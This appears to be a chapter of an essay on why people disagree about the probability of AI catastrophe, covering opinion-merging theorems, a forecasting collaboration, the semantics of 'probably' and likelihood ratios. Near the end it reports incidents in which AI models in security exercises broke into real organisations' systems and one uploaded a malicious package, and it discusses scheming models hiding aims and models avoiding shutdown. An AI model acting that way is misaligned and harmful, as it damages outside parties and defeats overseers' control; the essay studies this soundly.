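Ramsey objected that people would agree more than they do if they all perceived the same probability relation. Personalists explain the agreement that does exist by the merging of opinions under shared evidence, as when ten shared reports left Ann and Ben both above 99.99%.

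Savage's version covers a repeated experiment. People consider a finite list of hypotheses and agree on how probable each possible observation is under each hypothesis. No two hypotheses make the same predictions, the observations are independent given the true hypothesis, and nobody gives that hypothesis a prior of 0. Under these conditions, everyone becomes almost certain of the true hypothesis as observations accumulate.

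David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962. Ann and Ben watch the same endless series of observations and conditionalize on each one. Neither gives probability 0 to anything about the series that the other considers possible. Let Pₙ be Ann's probabilities after n observations and Qₙ Ben's. Then both are certain, in the sense of giving it probability 1, that

max |Pₙ(A) − Qₙ(A)| → 0,

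where the maximum (strictly, the least upper bound) is over all claims A about the series. The theorem doesn't require independent observations or an agreed list of hypotheses. It does require an axiom about infinite sums of probabilities that de Finetti himself rejected.

The condition about probability 0 is stronger than it looks. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on each toss, and Ben is certain that the chance is 60%. Both think any finite sequence of heads and tails is possible. But Ann gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of 60%, and Ben gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of 50%. They will never agree about the next toss, however many tosses they watch.

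For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the theorem can hold and still be useless. Suppose Ann is certain that the risk is 0.1% a year forever, and Ben is certain that it is 1% a year forever. Both are certain that a catastrophe will happen eventually, and both give every possible year some probability, so they meet the theorem's condition. But their opinions merge only when the catastrophe happens and they both know its date. Until then, Ann still puts the risk for the coming year at 0.1% and Ben still puts it at 1%, however many years pass without a catastrophe.

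Opinions can also merge because the forecast period is ending. Suppose Ann spreads her 2% evenly over the 74 years to 2100, and Ben does the same with his 40%. After 37 years without a catastrophe, she will be at 1% and he will be at 25%. If there is still no catastrophe by the end of the century, both will be close to 0. The ratio between their odds will not have changed, and their agreement will come too late to inform the decisions governments had to make about AI before 2100.

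Savage's result is more useful for things that happen often, such as models disobeying orders in tests. Ann and Ben could come to agree almost exactly about how often this happens, say in 3% of tests. But Ann may still think the probability of catastrophe given that rate is 2%, while Ben thinks it is 40%. More tests of the same kind won't bring these conditional probabilities together.

### Eight weeks of argument

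The adversarial collaboration of 22 people offers some evidence about how far argument can reduce disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts whom the Institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

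For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their p(doom). Here doom meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
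| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The ratio between the groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210, partly for reasons other than argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

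Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from a lack of effort or from misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the gap either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, so a personalist waiting for opinions to merge would need many such answers.

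Part of the gap came from the question's deadline. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, the groups nearly agreed. The sceptics mostly expected the trouble to come later. They also thought it would remain difficult for AI to kill everyone, and that society would respond better to the danger.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. Both groups knew that humans had driven many large mammals to extinction and that most changes are slow, but they disagreed about how relevant each fact was to AI. This looks like a difference in priors, but it could also reflect a mistake, or experience that only one group had.

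The study could not separate these. The Institute chose people because they disagreed, and they came from different professions with different knowledge. The sceptics also spent more than twice as long on the project. The study was published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Its subtitle fairly refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", but eight weeks is a short time to pass on what someone has learned in a career.

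Some of the short-term forecasts from the Institute's 2022 tournament can now be checked, though its participants were not the same two groups. In September 2025, the Institute found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on several benchmarks, while the experts had given about 25%.

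This is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. In the collaboration, the sceptics were 90% sure that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant work by 2100, yet they put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%.

### Similar views of the present

A larger survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern when it compared 1,334 of Anthropic's staff with 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff and only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, against 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of four fifths or more of the work they do now.

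Even though the groups agree about the present, they may have different evidence, not just different priors. Two people can agree on how tall a child is today and make different forecasts because only one of them has watched her grow. Anthropic's staff work with the newest models every day, and 59% of them said that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the US adults who used AI at work. People who already expected rapid progress may also have been more likely to apply for jobs there, and staff have a financial interest in the company's success.

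The percentages are also shares of people, not credences. If people say they expect a discovery whenever they think it more likely than not, someone at 51% counts the same as someone at 99%. Two populations with nearly the same opinions, one clustered just above 50% and the other just below, would then give very different survey results. In addition, members of the public could answer "don't know", and the analysis left those answers out, whereas the staff could only skip a question.

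One result does suggest that the groups reason alike. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relation was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

To isolate priors, researchers would have to give everyone the same evidence and check that they judged its strength the same way. They could ask participants how probable a test result would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it were not, then show them the result and see whether their odds changed as their answers implied. This would reveal some errors and disagreements about evidence. But participants' starting odds would still depend on everything they had learned before the experiment, so it could not measure a prior in Williamson's sense, which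 is the plausibility of a catastrophe before any investigation.

### What Ann and Ben should check

Ann and Ben can do something similar for themselves by ruling out other explanations before they blame their priors.

- Are they answering the same question, with the same definition, date and conditions?
- Does either have relevant evidence that the other lacks?
- Has either made a mistake, such as counting a report twice or giving probabilities that don't fit together?
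- If they still disagree, where did their starting opinions come from?

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. The moral premises need care because how bad a catastrophe would be should not affect how probable it is.

Suppose Ben realizes that he had been picturing only futures with rapid AI progress, although he and Ann had agreed to add no conditions. Allowing for slower progress lowers his probability to 30%. He and Ann then tell each other what they have learned at work. Her experience of software projects halves his odds, and his knowledge of arms races doubles hers. Finally, Ben notices that he has counted one incident twice, which had wrongly doubled his odds.

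| After checking | Ann | Ben | Ben's odds divided by Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 40% | 33 |
| The question | 2% | 30% | 21 |
| Their evidence | 3.9% | 17.6% | 5 |
| Their reasoning | 3.9% | 9.7% | 2.6 |

These figures are invented, and the 22 forecasters' experience suggests that real gaps shrink much less. But in this example, most of Ann and Ben's disagreement disappears without anyone deciding whether uniqueness is true. The rest may come from different priors or from evidence that neither can put into words.

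A defender of uniqueness will say that at least one of Ann and Ben is still wrong, and a permissivist will say that both may be right. It isn't obvious that the two sides would give Ann different advice. In the abstract of the talk *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggests that on some views the dispute has come "dangerously close to being merely verbal". But the two sides do differ over what Ann may say about Ben. If uniqueness is true and they have the same evidence, she cannot stand by her 3.9% and also call his 9.7% fully rational.

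## What people assert, and dispute, when they state a probability of catastrophe

Ann can call Ben's 9.7% irrational without calling it false. Whether she can also call it false depends on what "There is a 9.7% probability of an AI catastrophe" means, and on whether such a sentence describes anything. Philosophers of language have mostly studied this question with examples about lost keys and absent colleagues, but public warnings about AI raise the same problem.

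### A high risk within three years

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That November he gave three public lectures in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told the audience he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He found it hard to say what counted as "high", but put the risk at about a coin flip if AI development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a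 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much.

These figures are compatible, even though a steady 10% a year comes to only 27% over three years, and a 50% chance over three years would need about 21% a year. The 50% figure assumes development at full speed, and Christiano expected much of the risk to come after the first year.

The evidence that the figures are relative to is less clear. Christiano said that recent progress had alarmed "people who have been tracking closely". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also sits on the board's safety committee, so he may know things that the public doesn't. He stressed in the interview that he was speaking as a private citizen,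 but that doesn't settle whether his opinion draws on confidential information.

Suppose a sceptic in the audience had called out, "No, there isn't." She would have been denying that there is a high risk, not that Christiano *thinks* there is one. *CIA Leaks* (von Fintel and Gillies 2008) gives a similar example about the weather. If someone says "I think it's raining", we can answer "No, it isn't", but "No, you don't" would be odd. Philosophers disagree about what it means for there to be a high risk.

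### Three accounts of "probably"

Philosophers call words such as "might", "must" and "probably" epistemic modals when they concern what someone knows or has evidence for. According to contextualism, a sentence containing an epistemic modal is about a body of information that the context determines. On this view, "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" is true if that information makes a catastrophe more likely than not. Keynes's elliptical reading is an early view of this kind.

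The linguist Angelika Kratzer, who developed the standard version, imagined a man approaching two people. The person further away can see only his outline and says he might be Fred. The nearer person can see that he is Martin and says he cannot be Fred. On Kratzer's account, both speak truly, because each sentence is about its speaker's evidence.

*Epistemic Modals in Context* (Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson 2005) and *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive* (MacFarlane 2008) defend relativism, the view that the truth of a sentence like "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" depends on the information of whoever is judging it. On this view, the sentence makes a single claim, which can be true as Ben judges it and false as Ann judges it. Egan and colleagues add that people should say only what is true as judged from their own situation, so Ben may have been right to say something that Ann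 correctly calls false.

Expressivists deny that the sentence describes anyone's information. If D is a catastrophe, then for Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, "probably D" sets a condition on probability functions:

P(D) > ½.

Someone who says "probably D" expresses a state of mind that meets this condition, and proposes that her listeners take it for granted too. She doesn't claim that any particular person's probabilities meet the condition. Ben's "40%" works the same way, with the condition P(D) = 0.4. Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, similarly takes the meaning of a sentence to be a set of probability measures instead of a set of possible worlds. In her later book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, she argues that people can believe, assert and even know contents of this kind.

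Expressing a credence is different from reporting one. If Ben reported his by saying "I am 40% confident", Ann could contradict him only by doubting his honesty or his self-knowledge.

### Arguing from different evidence

MacFarlane imagines two research teams, unaware of each other, that have been investigating whether a species of snail lives in Hawaii. They meet and argue about whether it is possible that the snails are on the Big Island. The teams have different evidence, but they do not seem to be talking past each other.

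If each speaker's claim is only about her own evidence, however, Ann's 2% and Ben's 40% are compatible, like "I'm hungry" said by one person and "I'm not" said by another. A contextualist can reply that the claims are about the speakers' combined evidence. But then Ann isn't entitled to say 2% until she has heard what Ben knows, and people regularly give a p(doom) without consulting the people they are talking to. MacFarlane adds that there is no natural limit to the group whose evidence counts, since anyone who later hears the claim may want to dispute it.

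Von Fintel and Gillies answer this in *'Might' Made Right* (2011) by letting the context leave open whose information counts. As MacFarlane explains their proposal in *Epistemic Modals* (2010), saying that something might be so puts several propositions into play at once. The speaker needs good grounds for only one of them, such as the one about her own information. A hearer can reject the claim if the strongest proposition she has an opinion about is false. That proposition will often be the one about everyone's combined information.

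The proposal works well for "might" because more information can only rule possibilities out, so a claim about a larger group's information is always stronger. But Ann and Ben's combined evidence could make a catastrophe more or less probable than either person's evidence does alone, so there may be no strongest proposition for a hearer to reject. The proposal would need a new rule to explain arguments about p(doom).

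Relativists and expressivists can more easily explain how Ann and Ben disagree. Relativists say that no single body of information makes both 2% and 40% true, and expressivists say that nobody can have both credences at once. But a relativist has to explain why Ann and Ben should argue if each number is true as its speaker judges it. MacFarlane answers that epistemic modals help people keep track of which possibilities are still open, so it is useful for such claims to be easy to make and easy to reject. An expressivist can add that people who have to agree on an AI policy need some common view of how likely a catastrophe is.

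### An eavesdropper who knows more

In Egan and colleagues' main example, Professor Granger is on a beach in the South Pacific when she hears a television reporter say that she might be in Prague. Neither the reporter nor his colleagues know that she isn't. She feels sure he has got something wrong, but she can't say what.

Suppose an engineer watching Christiano's lecture online knows of an unpublished discovery that makes AI much easier to control. She thinks, "He's wrong, the risk is low." His claim may well have been true if it was only about the evidence he had. But if it also covered her evidence, he wasn't justified in making it, because he couldn't have known what she knew.

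Von Fintel and Gillies reply that a person who says "That's wrong" may be rejecting something other than the "might" claim. In the game Mastermind, where one player has to work out the other's hidden row of coloured pegs, a player may say "There might be two reds", and the other may answer "That's wrong. There aren't." The second player is rejecting the claim that there are two reds, not the claim that there might be. A hearer can also object to a speaker's grounds. If a spy plants false clues and his enemy believes them, the enemy was wrong to rely on them, even if the "might" claim he based on them was true.

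MacFarlane points out that the Mastermind reply doesn't extend to "unlikely". If you say it's unlikely that Joe is in Boston, I can't answer "That's wrong, I just saw him down the hall", although it is false that Joe is in Boston. My denial has to be about how likely it is that he is there. This is more relevant to p(doom) than the examples with "might", because the engineer is disputing a degree of risk. The point about grounds still helps the contextualist, since the engineer may only mean that Christiano's evidence is out of date.

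The relativist has the simplest explanation of the engineer's reaction, but has trouble explaining how we judge such claims later. In an example from von Fintel and Gillies, you glimpse a black face card as it goes into an envelope, and you say it might be the king of spades. Ten years later we open the envelope and find the jack of clubs. It would be silly to call what you said false. Similarly, if 2027 passes without a takeover, everyone's information in 2028 will give a takeover in 2027 a probability of 0, yet "There was a 10% risk of a takeover in 2027" could still be true. MacFarlane notes that relativists can let the relevant information vary with the time a sentence is about. That may explain the past-tense sentence, but it doesn't explain why nobody wants to call the old remark about the card false.

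An expressivist will say that the engineer's "He's wrong" is a refusal to adopt the state of mind Christiano expressed. Yalcin also offers an explanation of why some of these claims sound like factual reports. When readers see in a newspaper that a cereal may reduce the risk of heart disease, they take the claim to be about research, because they want their own assumptions to match what experts know. Christiano's mention of people who track the field closely invites the same reaction. A listener who knows little about AI would then ask whether "high risk" fits what the experts know, rather than her own information. That test is hard to apply because AI experts disagree and some have confidential evidence.

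### Taking it back

In another of MacFarlane's examples, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and George replies that he has just seen Joe in Berkeley. Sally would naturally answer, "Okay, then, scratch that. I was wrong." It would be strange for her to insist that what she said was true. If she had only been describing what she knew, she would have had no reason to take it back.

But speakers can also refuse to withdraw such a claim. In an example from von Fintel and Gillies, Alex says that the keys might be in the drawer. Billy looks, finds nothing and asks crossly why Alex said that. Alex answers that she only said they *might* be there. MacFarlane replies that Alex is defending her decision to speak, which was reasonable, and that whether she must now withdraw the claim is a separate question. If misleading evidence leads a detective to accuse the wrong person, the accusation was reasonable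 when he made it, but he still has to withdraw it.

Numerical probabilities seem to fit this less well. When Ann learned that a model had hidden a dangerous ability, she raised her probability from 2% to about 7.5%. A contextualist can say, as Keynes would, that her 2% is still true of her old evidence. A relativist has to say that it is false as she judges it now and that she ought to retract it. For an expressivist, she now expresses a different credence. Forecasters usually describe such a change as an update, and few would say that last month's number was false unless they had found a mistake in it. Retraction sounds more natural for Christiano's "high risk" than for his 10%, perhaps because people can easily treat a flat warning as a claim about what will happen.

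### Supposing there will be no catastrophe

"Suppose there will be no AI catastrophe and there probably will be" sounds like nonsense. Yalcin noticed the same problem with sentences about rain. But "Suppose there will be no AI catastrophe, although today's evidence makes one probable" makes sense, and describes a future in which that evidence turns out to be misleading. If "probably" just meant "today's evidence makes it probable", the two sentences should be equally easy to understand.

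We can't solve this by saying that "There will be no catastrophe" and "There will probably be one" contradict each other in the ordinary way. If they could never both be true, any catastrophe that was probable would have to happen. Yalcin's solution is to treat supposing something as considering a body of information that includes it. The first half of the sentence then requires P(D) = 0 and the second requires P(D) > ½, and no probability function can meet both requirements. But P(D) > ½ doesn't require D to be true, so a catastrophe can be probable and still not happen.

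This is the best case for expressivism, but its rivals have answers. MacFarlane treats how these words behave inside longer sentences as a separate question, on which a relativist can adopt much the same rule as Yalcin. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne defend an explanation within the orthodox, contextualist framework. A contextualist can say, for example, that supposing something adds it to the information that "probably" is about. If we suppose that there will be no catastrophe, "probably" is then about today's evidence plus that supposition, and on that information a catastrophe has probability zero.

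### What ordinary speakers say

Much of the argument for relativism depends on how people would react to such cases. Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, tested these reactions in four online experiments. In the first three, participants read about Fat Tony, a gangster who fakes his own death. One expert examines the planted evidence and says that Fat Tony is dead, while another says that he might be.

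In the first experiment, 130 participants each rated one statement, such as "What Expert B said is false", from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In the second, 123 people read that Fat Tony watched the experts on television, and rated his verdict on what they said. In the third, the story added that both experts later learned the truth and said "I was wrong". The 82 participants mostly agreed that the first expert was right to say this, but gave middling ratings when asked the same about the more cautious expert.

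The fourth experiment used MacFarlane's own example. Its 159 participants judged either whether Sally's statement about Joe was false or whether it would be appropriate for her to take it back. In a 2015 follow-up, the philosopher Justin Khoo asked people whether it would be appropriate to reject the cautious expert's claim. The table shows the average ratings for "might", as summarised in *Might do better* (Beddor and Egan, 2018).

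| Experiment | "It is true" | "It is false" | Appropriate to retract or reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Yalcin: readers judge the expert | About 5 | About 2 | Not asked |
| Knobe and Yalcin: readers judge Fat Tony's verdict | About 5 | About 3 | Not asked |
| Knobe and Yalcin: Joe in Boston | Not asked | About 3 | Above 5 |
| Khoo: readers judge the expert | Not given | 2.4 | 5 |

Participants knew that Fat Tony was alive, so a simple relativism predicts that they would call Sally's statement "He might be dead" false. On the whole they called it true, but they also thought it appropriate for her to take it back. Knobe and Yalcin suggest that a person who retracts something withdraws its effect on the conversation, and need not think it was false. People can also take back questions and commands, which are neither true nor false. This fits expressivism well but is awkward for contextualists,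 who have to explain why anyone should take back a true statement.

*Epistemic Modal Disagreement* (2015) describes two studies in which participants were asked directly whether the speakers in such cases disagreed. Their answers did not match the relativist's predictions either. But Beddor and Egan found that judgements of truth shift with the question people are trying to answer. They propose a flexible relativism, in which a judge's purposes help determine whose information matters. A committee deciding whether to pause AI development might judge Christiano's warning by everything it knows, while a committee reviewing his record as a forecaster would judge it by what he knew at the time.

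Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, objects that "true" is ambiguous in such experiments. Some participants may take it to mean true given the facts of the story, and others true given what the speaker believed. She also tested whether people think retraction is required, as MacFarlane's theory says, rather than merely appropriate. Neither English speakers in North America nor Spanish speakers in Spain agreed that it was required. She also asked the Spanish speakers, but not the English speakers, whether it was appropriate, and they were more willing to agree with that. Markus Kneer independently reached the same result.

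The evidence therefore counts against the simplest relativism, but it is only indirectly relevant to p(doom). These experiments used "might", not "probably" or a percentage, and in the main ones the participants knew that what was said to be possible was in fact false. Nobody can know that there will be no catastrophe by 2100 until the century is over. A more direct test would give people a forecast of 2%, then new evidence that supports 7.5%, and ask whether the first figure was false.

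### Meaning and support

None of this settles whether Keynes or Ramsey was right. According to contextualism, "probably" is about a body of information, but that information may not support the claim that a catastrophe will happen to any definite degree. If no such degrees exist, the contextualist must either say that many ordinary statements of probability are untrue or take them to be about somebody's credences.

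Expressivism also allows some coherent credences to be better than others. An expressivist can hold that Ben's "40%" does not describe any evidence and still think that his credence fits the evidence badly. Similarly, the command "Close the window" is neither true nor false, but there may be good or bad reasons for giving it. An expressivist can accept Williamson's view that evidence supports claims to objective degrees, and use it to criticise credences rather than to explain what "probably" means.

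Two people can contradict each other by expressing credences that nobody could hold together. This weakens a possible argument for evidential probability, that because Ann and Ben seem to contradict each other, there must be a fact about the evidence that at least one of them has got wrong. Personalists have good reason to explain the disagreement as one between expressed credences, because if "40%" merely reported Ben's credence, Ann would have nothing to dispute.

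### When Ann and Ben really disagree

The accounts give Ann different things to say about Ben's original 40%.

| Account | What Ben does by saying "40%" | What Ann can say, keeping her 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism, with each speaker's own evidence | Describes what his evidence supports | His figure may be true, and so may hers |
| Contextualism, with their combined evidence | Describes what their evidence supports together | At most one figure is true, and neither of them can tell which before they compare notes |
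| Relativism | Makes a claim whose truth depends on who is judging | It is false as she judges it, though he may have been right to say it |
| Expressivism | Expresses his credence | She rejects it, without having to say that he has misdescribed anything |

Adding "on the published evidence" removes much of this difference, because the speaker has said which information she means. If Ann says "On the published evidence, 2%" and Ben says "On everything I know, 40%", he can accept her figure and keep his own, so they may not disagree. The same is true if both refer to published evidence but Ann stopped reading in May and Ben in November.

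If both people mean the same documents, the phrase does not remove their dispute. A believer in evidential probability will say that at least one person has misjudged what the documents support, while a personalist will say that the two may just have different conditional credences.

Adding "on the published evidence" also changes what a speaker commits herself to. "There probably won't be a catastrophe, but there probably will" is absurd, but "On the published evidence there probably won't be a catastrophe, but there probably will" makes sense. Ben's sister might say it if her company had discovered something worse than the one hidden ability. So listeners can't tell from a figure based on published evidence what the speaker herself expects. If Christiano had said that the published evidence supported a 10% risk, outsiders could have checked his reasoning, but they would still have wanted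 to know whether his own figure was higher.

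## Reporting likelihood ratios instead of a p(doom)

Instead of a p(doom), a speaker could report a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and listeners could multiply their own prior odds by it. Christiano, for example, could have told his audience how strongly each recent event supported his fear. Ann and Ben could both use the same ratio, although no single p(doom) would suit them both.

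### From codebreaking to the courtroom

The mathematician Alan Turing used likelihood ratios to break German ciphers during the Second World War. His paper from that period, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset version 2015), illustrates the method by working out the odds that a particular man died of heart failure. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Turing used made-up statistics to give three facts likelihood ratios in favour of heart failure: 8/3 for the man dying in bed, 12/5 for his father having died of heart failure, and 10 for the man's bedroom being on the ground floor. Together the ratios multiply the prior odds by 64, which gives 16 to 1.

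A cipher can involve thousands of such ratios, so Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying. He measured evidence e for a hypothesis h in decibans:

W = 10 log₁₀ [P(e | h) / P(e | not-h)].

The three facts about the dead man score 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, explains in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that the unit was named after Banbury, where printers produced the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence people could perceive, and expected the scale to improve the judgement of doctors and lawyers. He called W the "weight of evidence". It differs from Keynes's evidential weight, which measures the amount of evidence and so rises even when new evidence counts against a hypothesis and lowers W.

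On this scale, Ann's 2% is −16.9 decibans and Ben's 40% is −1.8. A report with a likelihood ratio of four adds 6 to each, so the gap between them stays at about 15.

Turing could rely on guessed priors when the evidence was strong. In one example, three messages all have the letters V and G in the same two places, and he guessed that the prior probability of a rule requiring this was 1 in 5,000,000. The messages are about 300 million times as probable under the rule as under random letters, so the odds rise to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. If his guess had been ten times too high, the odds would still have been 6 to 1.

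Forensic scientists separate likelihood ratios from priors for a different reason. A fingerprint examiner knows about fingerprints, while the judge or jury hears all the other evidence and decides on guilt. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) therefore has the expert supply the ratio and the court supply the prior odds. The fallacy is to confuse the probability of a match if the accused is innocent with the probability that he is innocent given a match. If one person in a million has the DNA profile from a crime scene, a match is a million times as probable if the accused left the DNA as if he did not. But in a country of 60 million, about 60 people match, so without other evidence he is probably innocent.

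ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), the current international standard for interpreting forensic evidence, covers both human judgement and statistical models. It lists likelihood ratios as one type of expert opinion, alongside categorical conclusions.

### What goes wrong when people share posteriors

Salamon and Rayhawk, in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* (2009), recommended the same practice for ordinary conversation. In their example, Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that a coin is biased, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Each tosses it five times. Jane gets five heads and arrives at a 65% probability that the coin is biased. James gets four heads and a tail and arrives at 39%. Jane's likelihood ratio is about 7.5 and James's about 2.5, so their combined evidence multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 4 by about 19, which gives a probability of 83%.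 Averaging their two probabilities would give 52%.

A listener who knew that both had started at 20% could have worked out the 83% from their posteriors. Ratios are more useful when listeners don't know a speaker's prior, as is usual with p(doom). When Ben's sister told the government "7.5%", officials could not tell whether she had secret evidence or was just pessimistic. They would have known if she had said "My evidence multiplies the odds by four". Two experts who both say 10% can even give Ann reasons to move her own probability in opposite directions, if one started at 2% and the other at 40%.

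Sharing posteriors can also make a group count one observation several times. Suppose Ann and three colleagues all start at 2%. Ann reads the report that a model hid a dangerous ability, multiplies her odds by four and announces 7.5%. The first colleague hasn't read it, but infers the factor of four from Ann's number and announces 7.5% too. The second hears both figures, treats them as independent evidence and multiplies by four twice, which gives 25%. The third hears all three figures, infers factors of 4, 4 and 16, and multiplies her odds by all of them. She arrives at 84%, although the group has only one report, which supports 7.5%.

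Exchanging ratios alone would not have prevented this, because the third colleague could still have heard "four" twice and multiplied her odds by sixteen. She needs to hear "four, for the report about the hidden ability" to realise that both people are referring to the same evidence.

People can also count a prior twice. If two people start at 2% and each reach 7.5% on independent evidence, the right combined figure is 25%. Someone who multiplies their posterior odds gets 0.7%, because both posteriors include the low prior.

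### If alignment is hard

Whether a likelihood ratio depends on priors is determined by the hypotheses it compares. Suppose that alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend, is either hard or easy. The probability of a catastrophe, D, is 50% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy. A new finding, e, has a probability of 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and affects the probability of catastrophe only by helping to show which is true. The likelihood ratio for "hard" against "easy" is 0.6/0.2 = 3, whatever anyone's prior.

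To get the ratio for catastrophe, we need the probability of e given D. A catastrophe can happen whether alignment is hard or easy, so this probability is an average:

P(e | D) = 0.6 × P(hard | D) + 0.2 × P(easy | D).

The same holds for not-D. If h is the prior probability that alignment is hard, Bayes' theorem gives

P(hard | D) = 0.5h / [0.5h + 0.05(1 − h)]

P(hard | not-D) = 0.5h / [0.5h + 0.95(1 − h)].

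With h at 10%, these come to 52.6% and 5.5%. The finding then has a probability of 0.411 given a catastrophe and 0.222 given no catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio is 1.85.

| Prior of "hard" | Probability of e given catastrophe | Probability of e given no catastrophe | Ratio for catastrophe | p(doom) before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.411 | 0.222 | 1.85 | 9.5%, 16.3% |
| 50% | 0.564 | 0.338 | 1.67 | 27.5%, 38.8% |
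| 90% | 0.596 | 0.530 | 1.12 | 45.5%, 48.4% |

Someone who is already 90% sure that alignment is hard expects it to be hard whether or not a catastrophe happens, so further evidence that it is hard should change her probability of catastrophe only slightly.

The same problem arises in court. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, give the general formula. If guilt covers several scenarios gᵢ and innocence several scenarios nⱼ, the ratio for guilt is

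Σᵢ P(e | gᵢ) P(gᵢ | guilt) / Σⱼ P(e | nⱼ) P(nⱼ | innocence).

The second factor in each sum is a prior. It makes no difference if the evidence is equally probable under every scenario on the same side, but "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" each cover very different futures.

So people should report ratios for hypotheses specific enough to predict the evidence, and judge separately how likely catastrophe is if those hypotheses are true. In the example so far, Ann and Ben have both given the report of a hidden ability a ratio of four for catastrophe itself. Two people with such different opinions about AI probably wouldn't agree on that ratio. They could more easily agree on one for a narrower claim, such as that the model's training had taught it to deceive testers.

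### Reckless models that hid nothing

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goals beyond the assigned task.

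Three hypotheses about such a model are that it is careful, reckless or scheming. A careful model harms outsiders only through an honest mistake. A reckless model pursues its task with too little regard for harm, but has no other aims. A scheming model has aims of its own and hides them from its overseers. The table gives invented probabilities for Ann and Ben, who differ only in their priors.

| | Careful | Reckless | Scheming |
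|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful actions like these | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that investigators find no concealment, given such actions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| Ann's prior | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Ann's posterior | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Ben's prior | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| Ben's posterior | 5% | 69% | 26% |

The harmful actions favour both "reckless" and "scheming" over "careful" by a factor of five. They raise Ann's p(doom) from 2% to 6.6% and Ben's from 40% to 45%. The lack of concealment then favours "reckless" over "scheming" by a factor of three, which lowers Ann's figure to 4.9% and Ben's to 28%. Ben's figure ends up lower than it began because he had mainly feared scheming, and the findings suggest recklessness, which both of them consider less dangerous. Together, the two findings have a likelihood ratio for catastrophe of about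 2.5 for Ann and 0.57 for Ben, so no single published ratio for catastrophe would have been right for both.

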